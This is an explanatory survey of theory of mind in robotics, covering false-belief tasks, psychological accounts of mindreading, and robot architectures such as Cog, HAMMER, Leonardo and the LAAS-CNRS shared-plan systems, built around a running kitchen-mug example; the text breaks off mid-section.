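# Theory of Mind in Robotics and Human-Robot Interaction: Architectures and Their Limits

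## What does it mean for a robot to have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes since the late 1970s. Roboticists began to build versions of it around 2000 because a robot that fetches tools for a mechanic or tidies a shared kitchen has to take into account what the person beside it knows and wants. No sensor measures these mental states, so the robot has to infer them from where the person looks, walks and reaches, and from what the person says. How it does this depends on its architecture, which is the way its perception, memory, reasoning and action modules are organised and what passes between them.

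The term "theory of mind" comes from work on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict how others will behave. Premack later added explanation to prediction, in a reappraisal quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001). In 1978, Premack and Woodruff asked only whether the chimpanzee attributed mental states at all, not whether its theory was good or complete. A robot's designer must eventually consider accuracy too, because a robot that acts on a wrong estimate of a person's mental state may do worse than one that makes no estimate.

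### The mug in the kitchen

Suppose Ana leaves her mug on the kitchen table and goes out. While she is away, a household robot puts the mug in the dishwasher. Ana comes back for another coffee.

Ana believes the mug is on the table, wants to drink coffee from it, and intends to walk to the table and pick it up. Her desire is different from her intention, since she could want coffee all morning without deciding to get any. An observer who knows her belief and desire can explain why she crosses the room, predict where she will stop, and adapt to her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the same uses with a man who leaves home to buy bananas.

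Ana's belief is also false, because the mug is now in the dishwasher. A robot with no model of her beliefs has a single record of the kitchen, which places the mug in the dishwasher, so it can only predict that she will look there. It may roll away from the dishwasher to make room for her and park in front of the table. When she stands at the table looking around, the robot cannot explain her behaviour and has no basis for telling her where the mug went. The designer could make it announce every object it moves, but then Ana would also hear about the things she had watched it move. A robot that keeps a second record of what Ana believes can compare the two and speak only when they differ in a way that matters to her.

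Many robots fill in that second record by perspective taking, which means computing what another agent can see or reach from its position. The robot traces lines of sight from Ana's head. While she sits at the table, the mug is in view, so the robot writes "on the table" in her record. Once she is on the street, she can't see into the kitchen, so the robot leaves that entry unchanged when the mug moves. In *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, Bianco and Ognibene (2019) distinguish this visual perspective taking from what they call mental perspective taking, which would extend to emotions and other states that can't be computed from geometry.

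Ana's belief about the mug is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes, and in human-robot interaction that someone is usually the robot. Ana doesn't know that the robot has been tidying, so she may assume it also believes the mug is on the table. If she then says "bring me the mug from the table" and the robot heads for the dishwasher, she may well think it has misheard. Premack and Woodruff gave "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" as an example of such embedding, and thought that people become uncomfortable at about four steps. According to Byom and Mutlu's *Theory of mind* (2013), children manage first-order tasks from about age four and second-order tasks between six and seven.

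### The false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came from one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out that she had completed a familiar sequence of events or picked what she would have done in the actor's place.

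*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes a more general difficulty raised by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators. An observer can often predict an action from the state of the world alone. If there is chocolate in the basket and somebody is searching for food, one can expect them to look in the basket without considering their beliefs. Likewise, if the robot had left the mug on the table, it could have predicted that Ana would walk there without having any model of her. An observer who tracks beliefs and one who tracks only objects will predict different actions only when the person's belief is false.

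In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based a test for children on this reasoning. The child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the child has to show where the character will look on returning. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. When children in the middle group answered incorrectly, they had misremembered the original location in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains few of their mistakes.

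Wimmer and Perner then continued the story, with the character wanting either to tell a friend where the object is or to mislead a rival. The character is mistaken, so would name the empty place when being honest and the object's real location when lying. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this right 85% of the time, so they could combine a belief with an intention even when this led to a counterintuitive answer.

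The version that most people know is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified from the original in 1985 so that children with autism could take it. It runs as follows:

1. Sally puts a piece of chocolate in her basket and leaves.
2. Anne takes the chocolate out of the basket and puts it in a box.
3. Sally returns.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the chocolate.

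A child passes by answering "in the basket" rather than "in the box", where the chocolate really is. Ana's kitchen has the same structure, except that the robot is both Anne and the child, because it moves the object and also has to predict where Ana will look for it.

A child who passes has predicted someone's action from that person's belief, setting aside what the child knows to be true. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Bloom and German point out, the child must also follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a variant that doesn't involve beliefs, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, rearranges it, and asks what the photograph shows. Yet two-year-olds, who are too young for the standard task, already adjust to what others know. In an experiment by Daniela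 O'Neill, they were more likely to name a toy and point to its place on a high shelf if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there.

Passing a false-belief test also doesn't mean that a child has a complete theory of mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a graded set of five tasks that Henry Wellman and David Liu gave preschoolers. North American and European children first grasp that people can want different things. They grasp false belief fourth and hidden emotion last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) notes that older children who pass false-belief tests may still have trouble working out how a person came by a belief, or how a false belief will make that person feel.

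Success on a false-belief task is harder to interpret in a robot than in a child or an animal. Bloom and German consider success informative, and remark that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. That is reasonable when no one has supplied the answer, but a programmer can write a single rule, "if the person was absent when the object moved, answer with the old location", and the robot will pass every Sally-Anne task. In *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (2019), Bianco and Ognibene discuss a less extreme case. A robot built by Grégoire Milliez and colleagues passed false-belief tasks using perspective taking, but its programmers had hard-coded the hypotheses it could form about where an unseen object might be. A pass does show that the robot keeps the person's beliefs separate from its own record of the world, at least in the situation tested.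 It doesn't show where the rules came from or whether the robot could change them.

### Three psychological accounts

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people attribute mental states to one another, and roboticists have borrowed from three of their accounts.

According to theory-theory, people apply a set of general principles about minds, mostly without noticing. For example, someone who wants a thing and believes it is in a certain place will tend to go there. Mental states play much the same role in these principles as unobservable causes do in science. Theory-theorists disagree about whether the principles change. Some place them in a mental module, a dedicated mechanism largely isolated from the person's other knowledge. Others, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, think children construct the theory from evidence and revise it as scientists would, adding the concept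 of false belief at around four. Engineers can implement theory-theory fairly directly by writing the principles as rules or as a probabilistic model. They then face a similar question to the psychologists, because they must decide whether the robot can revise those principles after it leaves the laboratory.

Simulation theorists think that people can do without most of this knowledge. To anticipate her opponent's move, a chess player can imagine having the opponent's aims and beliefs and decide what she would do. The idea appeals to roboticists because a robot already has machinery for choosing its own actions, and can run that machinery on Ana's goals and beliefs. Simulation works best when observer and observed are alike, but a wheeled robot is unlike Ana. Bianco and Ognibene also discuss quarantine failure, in which the observer's own mental states leak into the simulation. If the robot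 fails to replace its own record of the kitchen with Ana's, it will predict that she will go straight to the dishwasher. Premack and Woodruff had already considered a simple form of this account, which they called empathy. They proposed to test it by changing the actor on the screen, because a subject who merely imagines its own response should make the same prediction for any actor.

The teleological account requires no mental states. It assumes that people reach their goals by the most efficient means their situation allows. The psychologist György Gergely presented it to roboticists in a keynote address, published as *What should a robot learn from an infant?* In one experiment he described, twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as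 before than when it went straight across, although they had never seen it take the straight path. A control group, for whom the obstacle had never been in the way, showed no such difference. Gergely concluded that infants relate an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, and can infer any one of these from the other two.

This account does not easily explain Ana's walk to the table, because the mug is in the dishwasher. An observer who considers only the real kitchen would find the walk inefficient and have to invent another goal for her. If the observer can also consider beliefs, the walk makes sense as the action of someone who thinks the mug is still on the table. *Perceptual teleology* contains a similar case, in which a person reaches straight for an object despite an obstacle, and an onlooker may infer that the person has not seen the obstacle. In *Teleological reasoning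 in infancy* (2003), Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra argue that the infant's principle of efficiency is the same one that later guides reasoning about mental states. Roboticists use this principle in inverse planning, which means inferring the goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible.

### What the robot can revise

Whichever account a designer starts from, the robot gets a human model, which is a set of assumptions about which goals a person may have, how beliefs form, and how goals and beliefs lead to action. Depending on the account, these assumptions come from written principles, the robot's own planner, or a presumption that people act efficiently. The designer separately decides how much of the model the robot may change once it has met the person. The robot can update the model at three levels, which the kitchen example distinguishes using the invented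 numbers below.

**(a) Updating the estimate of Ana's present belief.** Ana may have glimpsed the robot through the window as it carried the mug away. The robot therefore gives a probability of 0.8 to her believing that the mug is on the table and 0.2 to her believing that it is in the dishwasher. According to its human model, a person who believes the mug is on the table goes there first with probability 0.9, and a person who believes it is in the dishwasher goes to the table first with probability 0.1. Ana walks to the table. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she believes the mug is there rises to

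(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97.

She looks down and sees no mug, and the robot revises its estimate again. All this happens within seconds, but the values the programmer set, 0.9 and 0.1, do not change.

**(b) Updating parameters that describe Ana.** Suppose that she walks to the cupboard instead. With the same model, the probability that she believes the mug is on the table drops to

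(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The robot concludes that she probably knows about the dishwasher, and says nothing. But Ana often takes a clean mug for her second coffee. On ten earlier occasions, when the old mug was still on the table and she knew it, she went to the table four times and to the cupboard six. If the robot treats its initial 0.9 as worth ten observations, nine of them trips to the table, the revised figure is 13 out of 20, or 0.65. With this figure, the same walk to the cupboard leaves the probability of a false belief at about 0.61, so the robot has reason to mention the mug. The robot calculated correctly both times, but its first answer was wrong because it had overestimated how often Ana goes to the table when she believes the mug is there. No amount of updating at level (a) would have corrected that estimate.

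**(c) Revising which goals, beliefs or rules the model contains.** Ana may have put the mug on a pile of bills to stop them blowing about. If the only goals in the model concern drinking and tidying, the robot can't arrive at this one by adjusting parameters. Or she may have heard the dishwasher running when she came in and concluded that the mug was in it. If beliefs in the model change only through sight, the robot will go on attributing to her a false belief that she has already given up. The robot would have to add a new goal to the model in the first case, and a rule for updating beliefs from sound in the second.

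In a fixed model, the designer sets the goals, rules and parameters before the interaction. A robot with a fixed model does only (a), but it can still look very responsive because its estimate of Ana may change with every step she takes. A robot with an adaptive model also does (b) or (c), revising the model's parameters or structure from experience with the person.

The border between (b) and (c) depends on what the designer has listed beforehand. If the model contains ten types of person and the robot works out which type Ana is, it is still choosing within a given set, however different the types are. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes PsychSim, a simulation platform that allows both. A PsychSim agent spreads its belief over a set of candidate models of another agent, and it can enlarge the set when none of the candidates explains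 what it has seen. But each candidate represents the other agent as trying to maximise some measure of utility, so the PsychSim agent will read goals into random behaviour.

Bianco and Ognibene, who reviewed seven architectures, use "adaptive" in another sense. They mean systems in which the programmer's input is small and the robot attributes mental states, reasons about them and reacts to them autonomously. Their companion paper adds that the robot itself would acquire the beliefs and infer the intentions. This sense concerns who does the attributing, while the levels above concern what experience with a particular person can change, and the two do not always go together. A neural network that learns from recordings of thousands of people and is then frozen may need hardly any hand-written rules and would come close to Bianco and Ognibene's sense, yet its model of Ana is fixed from the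 day she meets it. A robot with a hand-written list of goals and one adjustable number for Ana's habits relies heavily on its programmer and still reaches level (b). The two senses are still related, because Bianco and Ognibene object that robots depend on highly prewired knowledge, which limits how far they can adjust to new tasks and to people who behave in unexpected ways.

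## How did the first robot architectures attribute mental states?

Cog was an upper-body humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with two arms, a movable head and four cameras. Brian Scassellati, then a doctoral student there, proposed in *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2000) to give Cog the abilities that make up a theory of mind in the order in which children acquire them. He drew on accounts by Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen, two of the psychologists behind the Sally-Anne task, who both divide theory of mind into modules that start working at different ages. The earliest modules depend mostly on vision, so an engineer can build them first and compare each with what infants do.

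### Cog and the developmental modules

Leslie sorts events by their causes. His Theory of Body module (ToBY) deals with objects that push one another, and his Theory of Mind Mechanism deals with agents, with one part for goals (ToMM-1) and another for beliefs (ToMM-2). Baron-Cohen begins with two things an infant can see, self-propelled motion and eye-like shapes, and describes four modules that build on them.

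| Module | What it represents | Age in children | State on Cog by 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie: ToBY | Physical causes, such as one ball launching another | Complete by 6–7 months | Working, as a test for animate motion |
| Leslie: ToMM-1 | Agents' goals and actions, such as approach and escape | From about 6 months | Partly covered by the intentionality detector |
| Leslie: ToMM-2 | Beliefs | 18–48 months | Absent |
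| Baron-Cohen: intentionality detector | Desires and goals ("she wants to go over there") | First 9 months | Working for approach and avoidance |
| Baron-Cohen: eye direction detector | Whether eyes are present and what they are looking at | First 9 months | Working, with head direction in place of gaze |
| Baron-Cohen: shared attention mechanism | That self and other are attending to the same thing | 9–18 months | Similar behaviour, without a separate module |
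| Baron-Cohen: theory of mind mechanism | Beliefs, tied together with the other mental states | 18–48 months | Absent |

Scassellati noticed that the two accounts could be combined, with ToBY picking out the self-propelled objects that Baron-Cohen's intentionality detector needs as input. ToBY can do this if one assumes that inanimate things obey simple physics and animate things often do not. At the time of the 2000 paper, Cog could direct its attention and find faces and eyes, but Scassellati was still working on the animacy test. His doctoral thesis, *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2001), describes the combined system in operation.

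Suppose Ana sits in front of Cog and reaches for a toy block. Filters for bright colour, motion and skin tone pick out the interesting parts of the image, and Cog turns its eyes and head towards the most conspicuous one. It then tracks several such points for a few seconds and passes their paths to ToBY, where five hand-written rules vote on whether each path belongs to something animate. One rule classes anything that stays still as inanimate. Another adds up a point's kinetic and potential energy and votes "animate" if the total rises, as it does when Ana lifts her hand off the table. Each vote lies between −1 and +1 and has a certainty between 0 and 1, and the rule with the largest product of the two decides.

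Scassellati compared ToBY with 32 adults, using 30 recordings in which a single dot moved across a black screen, so that the adults had no more information than the robot. ToBY classified 23 recordings correctly and the average adult 22, while the adults' majority judgment was correct for 28. ToBY classified all five swinging pendulums as animate because none of its rules covered repetitive motion, whereas most of the adults recognised them as inanimate.

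Once Cog has found something animate, it looks for a face. Its cameras couldn't resolve a person's gaze from more than a few feet away, so Scassellati used the direction of the head. Cog projects a cone from the face, extending 15 degrees to either side, and gives priority to anything inside the cone, especially if it is close to the face. As a result, Cog tends to look at the first conspicuous object along Ana's line of sight, as nine-month-old infants do. Meanwhile, the intentionality detector checks whether Ana's hand is moving towards the block, and if so records that she wants it. In one demonstration, when a person reached for the block, Cog reached for it too.

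Cog could therefore attribute attention and a simple kind of desire. Scassellati left belief to future work and suggested the rule "if he sees what I see, then he knows what I know." The rule would handle Ana's mug correctly, since she did not see the robot move it. But Cog kept no lasting record of objects that it could have attributed to her, and it treated anything that left the camera's view and came back as a new object. Scassellati wrote that no computational system of the time could pass a false-belief task using real-world input. He thought it trivial, though, to build one that passed when someone supplied the rules and an abstract description of the scene.

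### HAMMER: recognising an action by preparing to perform it

Scassellati wrote special rules for interpreting people. In self-simulation, which roboticists took from the simulation theory described above, the robot instead interprets people with the machinery that controls its own behaviour. *Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions* (Demiris and Khadhouri, 2006) reviewed one such architecture, HAMMER, named after the initials of the title.

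HAMMER consists of many pairs of models. In each pair, an inverse model takes a goal and the current situation and produces a motor command. A forward model takes that command and predicts what the situation will be a moment later. Each pair stands for one action, such as grasping a mug or opening a cupboard. When the robot acts for itself, the pairs compete for control of its motors. When it watches someone else, it keeps the commands from reaching the motors and uses the same pairs for recognition:

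1. The robot gives every inverse model the situation of the person it is watching, for example the position of Ana's hand.
2. Each inverse model produces the command that the robot would issue in her place if it had that model's goal.
3. The paired forward model predicts where the hand will be next.
4. The robot compares each prediction with where the hand actually goes. It raises its confidence in pairs that predicted well and lowers it in the others.
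5. It repeats the cycle as the movement continues, and takes the pair with the highest confidence as its best guess about what she is doing.

As an invented example, suppose "grasp the mug" predicts that Ana's hand will move 5 cm left, and "open the cupboard" predicts 5 cm up. Her hand moves 4 cm left and 1 cm up. The first prediction is off by about 1.4 cm and the second by about 5.7 cm, so well before she touches anything, the robot becomes more confident that she is reaching for the mug.

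Each pair needs its own information, so a robot running many pairs at once may not be able to look at everything in time. The mug pair, for example, needs the positions of the hand and the mug, while the cupboard pair needs those of the hand and the handle. HAMMER therefore directs the robot's attention according to what the competing pairs need. Each pair sends a request for information, and the robot chooses which requests to serve, for instance by favouring the pairs in which it has most confidence. Demiris and Khadhouri tested several strategies for allocating resources and reported significant performance gains from controlling attention this way. *Content-based control of goal-directed attention during human action perception* (2008) developed the idea further, and a later extension has the robot actively seek out missing information.

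HAMMER's basic cycle identifies an action and its goal but keeps no record of what the person believes. If the robot runs it with the mug's real position, the "grasp the mug" pair predicts that Ana's hand will move towards the dishwasher. When she reaches for the table instead, the robot lowers its confidence in the correct goal.

### Leonardo's second set of beliefs

Leonardo, a humanlike robot with 65 degrees of freedom at the MIT Media Lab, simulated beliefs as well as movements. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, describe two modes that run in parallel. In generation mode, the robot forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them. In simulation mode, it uses the same subsystems to work out a person's beliefs and goals.

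A belief in Leonardo is a record of one object, with its properties and their history. The robot updates its beliefs in a cycle of three steps:

- **Create.** Every new observation becomes a provisional belief. One camera might report a red button and another a light, both at the same place.
- **Merge.** The robot computes a weighted distance between beliefs, based on position and other features, and keeps merging the closest pair until no two are closer than a threshold. The button and the light become a single belief in a red button that is on. The designer can add rules that keep some things apart, so that a hand resting on a button doesn't merge with it.
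- **Cull.** The robot deletes beliefs that have gone stale.

Leonardo runs a second copy of this cycle to model the person's beliefs. It keeps only observations that fall within a cone in front of the person's head and are not blocked by a detected obstacle. It then converts the positions of these observations to the person's point of view and feeds them into the second belief set.

The second belief set holds both what Ana can see now and what she remembers. A simpler design, which kept one set of beliefs and labeled each object as visible or invisible to her, would hold only what she can see now. In one of Breazeal and colleagues' examples, someone swaps the snacks in two boxes and closes the lids while another person is away. When that person returns, Leonardo updates its record of their beliefs to show that the boxes are closed, but the record still places the snacks where the person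 last saw them.

Leonardo infers goals from its own task knowledge, which it stores as schemas. A schema links the conditions for an action, the action itself and the result it should achieve, and the result of one schema can be the condition for another. To get cookies from a locked box, for example, the robot unlocks the box, opens it and takes the cookies. The robot plans its own actions by working back from the goal to the first step, and infers a person's goal by working forward from the step it observes.

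Suppose a person believes there are cookies in box A, but someone has swapped them with the chips in box B. Leonardo matches the person's arm movement to a reach in its own repertoire. Because the hand is near a lock, the robot infers that the person is trying to unlock it. It finds the box within 20 cm of the lock, looks up that box's contents *in the person's belief set*, and concludes that the person wants cookies. If any step has more than one possible continuation, it stops at the last goal it could identify. To help, it switches to its own beliefs, finds that the cookies are in box B, and plans its actions accordingly.

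### Comparing Leonardo with people

Breazeal and colleagues tested this ability with four versions of the Sally-Anne task in which the subject had to help someone instead of answering a question. They gave the same tasks to 20 adults. Each adult sat opposite a partner, in fact an actor working with the experimenters, who was trying to open a sealed box containing either cookies or chips. The adult had a packet of each but could hand over only one, and was not allowed to talk to the partner. Leonardo couldn't pick up the packets, so it had a remote control that opened one of two small boxes next to the partner, one holding cookies and the other chips. In a separate condition, it had no remote control and could only point.

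| Task | Situation | Adults who gave the right item | Adults who gave the wrong item | Leonardo with remote control | Leonardo without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The partner knows where the food is | 16 | 2 | Opened the right box | Did nothing |
| 2 | The food was swapped while the partner was out | 14 | 3 | Opened the right box | Pointed to the food |
| 3 | As in task 2, but the partner is looking for a key in a third box | 13 | 0 | Opened the right box | Pointed to the useful key |
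| 4a | Two partners; this one missed the swap | 14 | 0 | Opened the right box | Pointed to the food |
| 4b | Two partners; this one saw the swap | 13 | 4 | Opened the right box | Did nothing |

Doing nothing was reasonable in tasks 1 and 4b, because the partner was already at the correct box. Most of the adults who gave neither item gestured instead. In task 3, for instance, five of them pointed to a lock, key or box that would help.

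Leonardo gave the right help in every case. This surprised Breazeal and colleagues, who had expected the adults to do better. However, the comparison favoured the robot. Several adults said they had trouble remembering where the food was and who believed what, while Leonardo had ten motion-capture cameras tracking reflective markers on the people and objects to the millimetre. The only foods were cookies and chips. The paper also lists only one behaviour per task and condition, so there is no success rate to compare with the adults' scores. The result shows that the belief sets and schemas produced appropriate help when perception was nearly perfect and there were few possible goals.

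A second study examined whether perspective taking helps in learning from a teacher. In one task, the teacher put pegs into all the blocks with holes except a blue one behind a barrier, which the learner could see but the teacher couldn't. A learner who ignores the teacher's viewpoint might conclude that the rule is "fill all but the blue one", while a learner who considers it might conclude "fill all the holes". Six of the 20 adults who watched a teacher in person chose a rule that fitted the teacher's viewpoint, compared with one of the 21 who saw only pictures on a computer. In another task, about which blocks "belonged" to the teacher, the figures were 16 of 20 and 7 of 21.

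A simulated Leonardo learned from the same demonstrations, because the physical robot wasn't dexterous enough. It ran one copy of its learning algorithm on its own beliefs and another on the teacher's, and adopted the rule learned from the teacher's. In all four tasks, it learned the rule most popular among adults who had met the teacher when perspective taking was on, and the rule most popular among those who had seen the pictures when it was off. The researchers had developed the learning system before running the human study. In the peg task, though, 13 of the 20 adults who met the teacher chose rules that fitted neither viewpoint clearly, so the most popular rule was a minority choice. Some of the difference between the two groups of adults may also come from how they answered, since those who had met the teacher rebuilt the arrangement with new blocks and the others picked an image.

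### Simulating consequences before acting

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used simulation to choose a robot's actions. Before acting, their robot, a small commercial humanoid called a NAO, simulated how each of several options would affect itself and a nearby human, and scored the outcomes. The scoring followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, obey them second and preserve itself third.

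No humans took part. A second NAO stood in for the person and walked towards one of two tables, either of which the experimenters could designate as dangerous. The first robot guessed where the stand-in was going by checking which table lay closest to its direction of gaze. It then considered going to either table or to one of three points on the stand-in's expected path. For each option it predicted where both robots would end up, and computed the stand-in's safety from its final distance *d* to the danger:

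safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

With distances in metres, someone who ended up at the dangerous table had a safety score of about 0.08, and someone who stopped half a metre away had a score of about 0.92. If the person's predicted safety score was 0.75 or lower, it alone determined the option's score. Otherwise, the option's score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot had obeyed any order.

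The robot behaved as intended in all four experiments. It avoided danger when left to itself, but walked into danger when ordered to. When the stand-in headed for the dangerous table, the robot stepped into its path and stopped it. If the robot had been ordered to go elsewhere, it did so afterwards.

The robot's human model consisted of four assumptions: the person walks in a straight line to a goal, is less safe near the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow orders. The model did not include beliefs, so the robot would block someone who knew about the danger and accepted it just as it would block someone who had no idea. The assumptions about movement suited the robot standing in for the person unusually well, because the experimenters had programmed it to walk to its goal and to stop within half a metre of the other robot, whereas a person might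 have walked around.

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) proposes such internal simulations as a computational model of the simulation theory of mind. But Leonardo and the NAO simulate people in different ways. Leonardo interprets a person with the schemas that produce its own behaviour, while the NAO runs a separate, hand-written model of a person forward in time. The rules in that model are closer to theory-theory, even though the robot uses them in a simulation.

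### When the person is not like the robot

In self-simulation, the designer replaces some of the robot's inputs with the person's and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The method therefore works to the extent that the person resembles the robot in the unchanged parts.

Leonardo replaces its viewpoint with the person's but keeps its own memory. The simulated person will remember where the cookies were for as long as Leonardo would, although adults in the human study had trouble remembering this. Leonardo also keeps its own schemas, so it can only recognise goals that it knows how to pursue. Breazeal and colleagues cite the computer scientist Martha Pollack, who criticised earlier plan-recognition programs for assuming that the observer and the person observed know the same ways of doing things. She also objected that the programs ignored the beliefs behind a plan, and so couldn't recognise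 a plan based on a mistake. Leonardo's second belief set addresses the objection about beliefs, but its goal inference still relies on shared know-how.

The household robot has the same trouble with Ana's coffee. It never drinks coffee, so it has no reason to have a schema for drinking it. The designer can add one, but the robot will use it only to interpret other people. With enough such additions, the designer has written a theory of people, and self-simulation was attractive because it avoided that work. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that the human model may be the hardest part of their architecture to build. They argue that it only has to be as complex as the robot and its task require, and point to a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer. This is plausible for a robot with one job, but less so for one that shares a kitchen. Laura Hiatt and colleagues later tried having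 the robot simulate several alternative versions of the person.

Learning does not automatically solve the problem, because a self-simulating robot mostly learns about itself. Demiris and Dearden describe how a robot can learn HAMMER's forward models by exploring its own movements. This helps it predict how its own arm will move, but it helps with Ana's arm only if hers works in a similar way. If the household robot learns that it can carry five mugs at once, it will start to expect that she can too, although nothing about her has changed.

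Leonardo came closer to learning about people in two ways. It learned to map a person's body onto its own by having the person imitate its poses, which adjusted its model to human anatomy but not to human goals. It could also learn new schemas from a teacher. Because it used its schemas to interpret people, each new task could in principle become a goal it could attribute to them, which would change the structure of its human model. Breazeal and colleagues tested learning and goal inference separately, so they did not show Leonardo attributing a newly learned goal to a person.

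### When the robot's own knowledge gets in

Even if Ana and the robot were alike in every relevant way, the simulation could still suffer quarantine failure, the leak that would make the robot expect her at the dishwasher. This failure can also make the robot mistake her goals. When Ana walks to the table, where the robot's own record shows only a newspaper, the robot infers from her movement that she wants to read, and hands her the newspaper. In Leonardo's second task, the same mistake would mean giving the partner the food that is now in the box instead of the food the partner expects to find there. Three of the 20 adults handed over the wrong item in that task, but two also did so in the first task, where nobody had a false belief, so the adults' own knowledge may not have caused the mistakes.

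Keeping two belief sets prevents this mix-up if the robot uses Ana's belief to work out what she wants and its own to find where the object really is. This method also depends on the filter that decides what enters Ana's record. For example, Ana might walk past the kitchen door, talking on the phone, just as the robot lifts the mug into the dishwasher. Her head is turned towards it and nothing blocks the view, so a filter like Leonardo's counts the move as seen. The robot writes "in the dishwasher" into her record, though she noticed nothing. When she comes back and walks to the table, both records agree, so the robot does not tell her where the mug is.

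## How does a robot keep track of what its partner knows during a shared task?

Leonardo's second belief set held facts about objects. A person working with a robot also needs to know how far the task has progressed. Suppose Ana and the robot are making breakfast, and the robot fills the coffee machine while she is in the hall. If she doesn't know this when she comes back, she may fill it again or wait for the robot to do it. Either mistake disrupts the shared plan, the ordered set of actions they have divided between them to reach a common goal.

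Rachid Alami's group at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, has worked on this problem since the mid-2000s. Its robots store what a person knows as explicit statements, such as "the mug is on the table", which the rest of the architecture can look up.

### From sensors to a set of facts for each person

Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Cognition for Social Human-Robot Interaction*, describe an architecture that combines geometric and symbolic knowledge. In the laboratory's systems, the data travel roughly as follows:

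1. Sensors supply the positions of objects and people, and the robot enters them in a three-dimensional model of the room.
2. A geometric reasoner turns the positions into symbolic facts. It works out, for example, that the mug is on the table, and that Ana can see it from her chair but can't reach it.
3. The robot takes Ana's perspective and writes the facts that she can perceive into a separate set for her.
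4. A planner uses the facts to decide who should do what. A supervisor then carries out the robot's part, follows what Ana does, and decides when to speak.

The translation into symbols makes planning manageable. Ana's hand passes through hundreds of positions as she picks up the mug, but the planner needs only the fact that she is holding it. But the planner can't account for anything the designer hasn't given a symbol, such as how full the mug is.

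The robot of Grégoire Milliez and colleagues passed false-belief tasks with hard-coded hypotheses about unseen objects. Dissing and Bolander (2020) report in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that it maintained a 3D model of the world over time and, like Leonardo, a separate belief base for each agent. Milliez and colleagues also used perspective taking to work out which object a person meant. If a kitchen has two mugs and Ana can see only one, she probably means that one when she asks for "the mug".

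### What has been done, and who knows it

Devin and Alami (2016), in *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, extended the person's record from objects to the task itself. Their robot's estimate of its partner's mental state has four parts, shown here for the breakfast:

- facts about the world, such as where the bread is;
- the state of the goal, for example that breakfast is still in progress;
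- the state of the plan that the two are following;
- the state of each action, for example that the robot has filled the coffee machine and that Ana still has to switch it on.

When Ana returns, she can find out for herself only about actions whose effects she can see. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning on Human Mental State* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) gives the example of a man who isn't paying attention while a robot puts sugar in his coffee and pushes the cup towards him. The cup's position is an observable fact, so he can see that it has moved when he looks up. He can't see whether the coffee has sugar in it, and would know only if he had watched the robot add it or if someone told him.

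The robot can therefore conclude that Ana knows about an action if she watched it happen or can now see its result. Otherwise it has to assume she thinks the action still needs to be done. The supervisor compares this estimate with the robot's own knowledge and has the robot speak if a difference could endanger the plan.

Suppose the robot sliced the bread, wiped the counter and filled the coffee machine with water while Ana was on the phone. She can see that the bread is sliced. She may not notice that the counter is clean, but nothing she has to do depends on it. She can't see into the water tank, though, and shouldn't switch the machine on until she knows it has water. The robot therefore tells her only that it has filled the machine.

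This supervisor works while the robot and Ana carry out the plan, so it can repair a gap in Ana's knowledge only after the gap appears. That is the best a robot can do about an unexpected phone call, but some absences are predictable. If the plan sends Ana to another room for the jam, the robot could work out beforehand what she will miss.

### Anticipating false beliefs while planning

The group's planner for this purpose is HATP/EHDA (human-aware task planning by emulating human decisions and actions). It uses hierarchical task networks, in which the designer specifies how to break a large task such as "cook pasta" into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. The planner uses one network for the robot and another for the person. Earlier versions of HATP planned as if the robot could assign work to the person. HATP/EHDA assumes that the robot can predict the person's choices but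 not control them. Its plan is therefore a tree that branches wherever the person might do one of several things, with a suitable robot response on every branch.

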